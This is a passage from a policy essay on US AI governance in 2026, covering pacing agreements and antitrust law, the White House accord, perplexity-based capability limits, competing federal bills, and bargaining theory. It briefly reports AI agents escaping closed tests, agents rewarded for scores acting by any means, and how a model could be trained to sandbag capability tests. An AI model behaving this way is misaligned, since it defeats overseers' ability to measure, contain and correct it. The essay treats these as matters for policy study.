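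Sacks could fairly object that the table exaggerates the reward for racing. A company whose agents attack strangers can lose customers and face lawsuits, so some caution is in its own interest. OpenAI paused its training after the July breach without any agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks it is in each lab's purely selfish interest to move more of its resources into safety work. If caution were rewarding enough, companies would do better by slowing down than by racing and would not need the government. But pausing to fix a fault hurts a company much less than staying behind a rival for a year or two, which is the kind of delay Amodei has in mind.

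The United States and China can be in the same position as A and B, but their problem is harder because no court or regulator has authority over them. Amodei suggests starting with agreements that serve everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A general slowdown would be much harder to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington needs leverage to get one that binds both countries.

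Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China while keeping export controls meant to hold Chinese AI back, and these aims are in tension. He could answer that the controls give the United States leverage to win China's cooperation. The Trump administration has not rejected all cooperation with China. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

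### The antitrust problem

The payoff table covers only the two companies. If "slow down" were relabeled "keep prices high", the same numbers would describe two firms tempted to undercut each other. Customers gain when both firms cut prices, so the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to improve products more slowly looks much like the agreements the law was written to prevent, even if its purpose is to protect the public.

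A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its members should be allowed to refuse to compete on price, because competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument. A company that joined a pacing agreement would risk having a similar defence rejected, which is why Amodei wanted a waiver from the US government.

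Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These are weak evidence of a pact, because Altman agreed with an opinion and promised to admit evaluators, and neither limits what OpenAI produces. But the suit shows why a promise of leniency from the Justice Department would not fully protect the companies, since private customers can sue under the same law.

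*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The Lawfare article takes the companies' difficulty more seriously, arguing that uncertainty about antitrust law, justified or not, discourages labs from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

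Both views leave room for a narrow protection that would let companies share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour without agreeing on how fast to develop new models. An agreement on speed would need broader protection, which the Defense Production Act might provide. The act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The federal emergency agency FEMA used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for AI would require the president's support, which Trump had just refused.

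### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives on 29 September, the same day that a Senate bill on AI failed to advance. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

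1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
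4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks manage risk in much the same way. The people who run a control are not allowed to certify that it works, and problems must be reported to someone senior. This arrangement would have been useful before the summer's incidents, several of which involved models reaching the internet from tests that should have been closed.

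The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duty for now, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

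The promises may have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deception, and shareholders of a listed company could sue if the claim cost them money. But these laws punish false statements, so they would not help against a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement truthfully.

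The deadlines for auditors, control standards and board reviews fall in December 2026. Outsiders will then be able to see who the auditors are, if the companies name them, but will find it harder to judge how good the controls are, because the accord sends the auditor's findings to a board committee. The voluntary commitments of 2023 had the same weakness. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, by contrast, may publish their findings.

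None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models, so Huang could sign without changing his mind about a slowdown. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, since an outside auditor need not have an employee's access. Amodei then asked for a law that would include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

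### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

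A limit needs a unit of measurement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token, or word fragment, at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

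perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the model's score is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would forbid models from scoring below some agreed number.

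Companies can forecast perplexity, which is a large advantage over most tests of ability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation, data and parameters. A company could therefore estimate before training whether a planned model would cross the perplexity threshold. It could not do the same for dangerous capabilities, Altman's preferred trigger for licences in 2023. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations did not.

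Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predict the next token better than people do. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, when it could barely write a working program. The labs would therefore have to find out which perplexity goes with which abilities, and check again as training methods change, rather than simply set the limit at a human score.

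Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company near the limit would want its model to look less capable than it is, and could train it to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other skills intact. The companies would also have to agree on the passages and on how to divide them into tokens, because both affect the score.

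He also objected that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for succeeding. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and keep building more dangerous agents. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue a high score by any means available, which is how OpenAI's agents behaved in July. Evaluators inside the companies might catch some of this, but only if the labs also gave them a measure of what agents can do.

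Any shared limit would also bring back the antitrust problem. Altman and Musk were expressing an opinion when they agreed with Amodei in September, but a common ceiling set by competitors on how capable their products may be would be an agreement that a court could examine.

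## Competing drafts of a US federal law

A federal statute would bind every developer in the country, whereas the White House accord created no legal duty and a shared limit on capability would bind only the companies that agreed to it. During 2026, company leaders, members of Congress and Anthropic's policy staff all proposed such a statute. Most of the detailed proposals require outside testing of the most capable models. They differ mainly over who can stop a model and who has to prove what beforehand.

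### What three chief executives proposed

In June Amodei asked for a law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an airliner's design before passengers fly in it. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

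He limited this power to the four risks and wanted protection against political favouritism, but did not say what form that protection should take. He also thought AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that the law would then have to be stricter. As part of the same proposal, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

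Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like FINRA, the private regulator that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. AI companies would fund the body and a federal agency would supervise it. It would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the plan and that Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", although Amodei wanted the body to have the power to block models from the start.

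Hassabis's plan is attractive because an industry body could pay for more expert staff than CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI had a budget of $15 million when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plans, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. But the companies would be paying their own supervisor, and a small developer would find the body's procedures harder to afford than Google would.

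Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. This would give the forum some power over governments that US law cannot bind, but only while they cannot get a good enough model from China.

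### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged that package the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

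The text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tier before it and some of its own:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
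- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

A company can comply with California's SB 53 by promising little and keeping that promise. The verifier's job is to fill this gap by deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of that disaster is below 1%. Nobody can measure such a chance directly, so two honest verifiers with different expectations of AI could reach opposite conclusions.

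Because the company chooses its verifier, the verifier may be tempted to be lenient. The bill relies on licensing to counter this. The Commerce Department may license only organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry. It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the company ignored the warning. People could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

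The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary can begin with a provisional order, without warning the company if there is no time. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

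The company cannot go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A federal trial court in Washington would then review the order under a deferential standard, asking whether the secretary acted reasonably and lawfully. The loser could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

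The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June. A provisional order could therefore have had the same effect and ended before any judge examined it. But the secretary would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order, set out the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would close off much of the route the administration took in June. An official who cited another reason, such as foreign espionage, could still argue that the restriction was lawful, and a court would have to decide how much the fear of catastrophe had influenced the decision.

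The bill could weaken over time because it lets Commerce raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As critics of Biden's order pointed out, better algorithms can let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The sponsors seem to have worried more about burdening small companies as computing gets cheaper, which is a reasonable concern, but the revenue and spending tests already deal with most of it.

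The bill would override the main parts of the California and New York laws by barring states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the reporting rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

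### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was considerably weaker than Amodei's essay on the two points that mattered most, the choice of evaluators and the power to block a model.

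In June he had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. The draft would only have them register with the Commerce Department, and it would let a company pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the draft, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The model would stay on sale until the government had shown such a risk, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has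 to show that an aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic could reply that the court would already have considered that harm when deciding whether there was an imminent risk. Even so, a judge who had found a danger to more than 50 lives would still have to weigh it against a company's losses.

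The most practical criticism concerned the evaluators, who could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for them, and it would have had no power to define what counts as a safe model.

The draft's provisions on state law covered much the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act's, but they would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then have tightened the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Clark, thinks AI may be fully able to improve itself next year. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from testing and automated AI research.

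Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on social media. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's ideas into legal language for a few offices that wanted to see it, and that it left out newer ideas such as pacing. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

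Cimino defended the role of the court. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the requirements must not be so strict that the government never uses it. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, where officials ask a judge for an order. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas losing control of an AI could be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards.

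Under the FRONTIER Act, the company goes to court while its model is switched off. Under Anthropic's draft, the government goes to court while the model is still running. A mistaken shutdown under the FRONTIER Act would deprive customers of a product for some weeks, whereas a delay in stopping a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft could lead to deaths. This favours the FRONTIER Act, provided that officials' mistakes are honest. Anthropic had reason to doubt that they would be, because it had lost two models in June and won a ruling in August that the government had punished it for its speech. Going to court also need not be slow, since a judge can act within hours in an emergency. The harder problem is that the judge would have to settle a technical question without relying on anyone's expertise.

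Cimino added that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. But according to Stanciuc, it barred any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. An export order that in effect suspends a model, as the one in June did, could count as either an export control or a suspension.

On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the document and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He acknowledged mistakes. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the draft as company policy.

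### Kill switches and the Senate's bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A company without a working switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million.

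The bill leaves most of the definitions to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This makes the law easier to update than one with a fixed threshold, but members of Congress would vote without knowing whom it affects. A kill switch works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. It would have stopped OpenAI's agents in July if someone had noticed them in time, but it would not have stopped a model that had copied itself to other computers.

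In September Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Altman for specific rules in 2023, tried to speed a kill-switch bill through the Senate, but his colleagues blocked him, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*.

That month senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill, which Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the most likely route to a law in 2026. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. California had tried to impose a similar duty with SB 1047. The negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and the talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out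 in Senate*. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

On 29 September, the day Trump and six executives signed the accord, one Republican's objection blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to make government review of frontier models mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects, so the objection shows only that support was not unanimous. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill and that the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

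In October, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was close to proposing another bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, Anthropic, which says Congress is moving too slowly, helped to delay the bill, though it may have thought the bill was a bad one.

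Two other Senate proposals are at opposite ends of the range. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI and inform later oversight, a plan Hawley called "pretty modest" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

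By early December, Congress had not enacted any of these bills. Any that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

### The proposals side by side

The table covers the proposals that describe how someone could stop or exclude a model. A dash means that the proposal, as published or reported, leaves that point open.

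| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Who may block | What they must show | Appeal | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Compute threshold | Federal agency or authorised private evaluators | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | — | Stays unless Congress passes a rigorous law |
| Hassabis | Frontier models | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | That body, if its reviews become mandatory | Failure to meet its standards | — | One national system |
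| Altman | Frontier models | US-led international forum | The forum, by refusing certification | Failure to meet its standards | — | One national system |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; verifiers only for the largest companies | Licensed verifier hired by the company | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Overrides duties on disclosure, audits and incidents |
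| Anthropic's draft, October | — | Self-certified evaluator | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk, judged without deference | — | Overrides similar duties and bars states from suspending models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that CISA defines | — | Homeland security secretary | Emergency such as loss of control | — | — |

### Which choices depend on forecasts

Some of these clauses reflect what their drafters expect AI to do, and others reflect whom the drafters trust. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a drafter with the same expectations about AI would keep the clause if they fully trusted the officials who would enforce the law. If so, the clause depends mostly on those expectations.

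Automated AI research would stay on Amodei's list of risks, because testing for it makes sense only if AI might soon speed up its own development. The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use would also stay, since a model can escape or help build its successor before anyone sells it. Sanders's ban depends almost entirely on the forecast, because there is little reason to ban superintelligence if nobody is likely to build it.

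Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the word "imminent", and whether it belongs there also depends on how fast AI will progress. The word suits a danger that gives some warning, such as a hacking tool that criminals are about to use, but not an intelligence explosion, because officials might have only days to act by the time they could show that the danger was imminent. A legislator who expects slower progress will want to keep the word, since without it an official could ban a product based on a prediction.

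If the drafters trusted the officials, they would not need the clauses that have a judge decide without deferring to them or that let only one secretary suspend a model. The choice between Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy would be a matter of convenience. Preemption is also mostly about power, because it settles whether California or Congress sets the rules. It is also a concession to win votes. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere else.

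Anthropic expects AI to change faster than almost any official does, yet its draft is the least adaptable of the bills and sets a demanding test for emergencies. The government's treatment of the company in 2026 explains the draft better than these forecasts do. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against the company than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

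A more generous explanation is the forecast that AI will soon give enormous power to whoever controls it. If that is right, a president who can switch off any company's model is dangerous too, and Amodei's June essay warned that governments could use AI to seize power. This is a good reason to involve a judge, but it does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves, because a judge who may not defer to the government's experts needs reliable evidence from somebody else.

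## How time horizons and risk estimates change the bargain

Officials who wait until a danger is imminent understand it better but have less time to act. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

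The dilemma gets worse as a technology speeds up. In his June essay, Amodei compares Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. He thought the government's first steps in 2026 were already at least a year late. Congress is slow; Winter and Bullock, two legal researchers, note in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

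But rules written early often target the wrong things. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Amodei says Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own safety policy. A company following a fixed list of requirements can end up putting 95% of its effort into things that hardly matter, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's policy.

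### A worked example

Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies $30 billion over two years while they set up the tests it requires, and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. These figures are invented.

Suppose a rule would cost $30 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage. A company leader who puts that chance at 50% expects the rule to cut it to 25%. The expected saving is $250 billion, far more than the rule costs. An official who puts the chance at 5% expects the rule to cut it to 2.5%, an expected saving of only $25 billion, so the official rejects it. The two would agree only if their estimates were both above 6% or both below it, because at 6% the expected saving equals the cost.

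A government and a frontier AI company can agree about what a rule costs and how well it works, yet reach opposite conclusions about it without either being careless or corrupt. A cheaper rule would suit both, as disclosure did in California.

Suppose an AI agent then escapes from a test and damages a bank, and the official raises the risk estimate from 5% to 20%. The same rule would now save $100 billion, more than three times its cost. The official could therefore reject the rule in May and demand it in July without being inconsistent, because only the risk estimate has changed.

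If Congress needs three years to pass the rule, the rule's value also depends on the official's time horizon. Assume the 20% chance of disaster covers the whole period in which the official expects danger, and that the disaster is equally likely in every year. The official could instead use an existing emergency power at once. It would cost the same $30 billion but cut the risk by only a quarter, because it was written for something else.

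| Period in which the official expects danger | Saving from a law in three years | Saving from an emergency order now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $85 billion | $50 billion |
| 4 years | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 years | Nothing | $50 billion |

With a 20-year horizon, 17 of the 20 percentage points of risk still lie ahead when the law takes effect, and the law halves them. With a four-year horizon, only five points are left, and halving them no longer justifies the law. An official with a short horizon will therefore use whatever power already exists, even knowing that it fits badly and that a law would be better. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a very short horizon, because they were worried about what hackers could do in the next few weeks.

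The example leaves out a good deal, including the benefits of AI that a rule might delay. Its result also depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the rule is worth having at any chance above 0.06%, so whether the chance is 5% or 50% doesn't change the decision. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the same reasoning can also support developing it. They are right that the extinction argument doesn't settle the matter, but it does mean that an official cannot dismiss a risk just by calling it unlikely.

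### Waiting for the other side to learn

People with different estimates can often still make a deal, such as a weaker rule now with a review in two years. An old explanation for why they fail is that each side expects better terms later, so no offer today satisfies both. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) argues that such optimism delays a deal only when each side also expects the other to learn.

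In his model, two players have to divide a dollar. In each round, one player, chosen at random, proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both lose a little, because a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. The player who makes more of the proposals has more bargaining power, and each player expects to make most of them.

Take some invented numbers. Player 1 starts out as confident as if he had already watched ten rounds and made the proposal in eight of them. Player 2 is equally confident that she will make 80% of the proposals. Their expectations add up to 160%, and Yildiz measures their joint optimism by the excess over 100%, which here is 0.6. As they play, they see the same rounds and learn the same things, so after t rounds their optimism is

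6 / (10 + t)

After ten rounds, their disagreement has fallen to 0.3. The players learn the most in the early rounds, and this causes them to delay agreement. Player 1 turns down a reasonable split because he expects the next few rounds to prove him right, after which player 2 will have to accept his terms. Player 2 turns him down for the same reason. They keep waiting even though, by their own estimates, some split today would leave both better off.

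The players settle when learning slows and neither can hope to change the other's mind much more. If each round of delay costs 1% of the dollar's value, they settle between rounds 10 and 13 under Yildiz's formulas. They are still far too optimistic then, and their optimism would take more than 580 rounds to become negligible.

More patient players take longer to settle. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by only 0.1%, they settle between rounds 63 and 66. The players settle immediately if both have the same 80% expectation but hold it as confidently as someone who has watched a hundred rounds, because neither then expects to persuade the other. Yildiz's *Bargaining without Common Prior* proves a more general version of this result for players who stay optimistic for long enough.

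Amodei expects officials to agree with him once they see the next models. An official who regards AI as normal technology expects that the predicted upheaval won't happen and that the companies will then ask for less. If companies and governments each expect the other to come round within a year or two, neither has much reason to compromise now.

*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) studies when people in a lawsuit settle if each expects the judge to side with them. They settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a kind of public information, and within about three months six executives had signed an accord with President Trump. But the accord was voluntary, and Congress still passed nothing.

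Elections offer another reason to wait. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) describes how each party holds out because it expects the vote to improve its bargaining position. The paper cites a count by the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that between 1947 and 1990 Congress enacted 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. The Senate's talks on an AI bill stalled about five weeks before the 2026 midterms, as the theory would predict, though Trump's opposition to regulation is a simpler explanation. The theory also predicts that Congress will pass fewer important laws in 2027 and 2028, which many company leaders consider the decisive years.

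### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about wars. Fighting is expensive, so two states should do better by agreeing in advance on whatever the war would decide. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree.

Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and gains by bluffing. An AI company knows more about its unreleased models than any official does. It could profit from exaggerating the danger if it wants rules that burden its rivals, or from playing it down if it wants to launch a model soon. A sincere warning can therefore sound like marketing. Officials also have secrets, including what their intelligence agencies know and how far they would go to stop a release.

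The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when one side cannot credibly promise how it will act once it becomes stronger. Suppose states A and B share land that yields 1 unit of income a year, and both value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so all the future income together is worth 10. B would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing, and from next year B's chance will be 20%. A war gives the winner all the land and costs each side 1.

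If B fights now, it can expect 6, which is 70% of 10 minus the cost of 1. If it waits, A will offer only what B could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is 1 (20% of 10 minus the same cost). B therefore attacks, because waiting would bring it only 1.9 even if A gave up the whole of the first year's income.

A and B would both have preferred to give B 65% of the income every year. That split is worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, while A can expect only 2 from war. But A would have every reason to demand more next year, and B knows it. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later more than it fears being attacked. Powell (2006) extended the argument and found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

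An official who expects AI companies to grow about as fast as earlier technology firms did has no urgent reason to confront one. But if the official expects a company to control the AI equivalent of a country of geniuses in two years, this year may be the government's last good chance to set terms. A company that shares this forecast should worry about what the government will do once it has such a system, and should want legal limits on the government before then. Dean Ball's account of how Washington reacted to Mythos fits this pattern.

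The two theories have nearly opposite implications for persuading officials that superintelligence is close. In Yildiz's model, the parties delay because they disagree about the future and expect to learn more, so persuading officials might produce a safety law. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the parties fight even though they agree about the future, so it might instead produce an attempt to take control of the companies.

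### Which assumptions fit AI policy

Fearon's commitment problem assumes that nobody can enforce a promise. This is nearly true between the United States and China. Inside the United States, Congress can write a promise into law and judges can hold both sides to it, so the problem should be milder. Some of it remains because the government is a party to the bargain and also writes the law. Courts also defer to the president on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

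Both theories treat each side as a single person who knows what he wants. This fits a company with a strong chief executive fairly well, but it fits the US government badly. When the Pentagon contradicted the commerce secretary about whether the dispute with Anthropic was over, the company's leaders could not be sure who could make a deal with them.

Yildiz also assumes that the players see the same events and draw the same lesson from them. They can hardly dispute, for example, who made the last proposal. In AI, people disagree about what the same evidence means, as officials and Anthropic did over Amazon's findings on Fable 5. If evidence never settles these disagreements, the parties may keep waiting for an event that will convince the other side.

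In the model, the players bear the losses from delay, but with AI much of the harm would fall on people outside the negotiations, such as a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down. Companies and officials can therefore be more patient than they should be, and by Yildiz's result, patience lengthens the delay. The dollar in his model also remains available until someone takes it, whereas a disaster could destroy much of what a good agreement on AI was meant to protect.

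### The forecasts of November 2026

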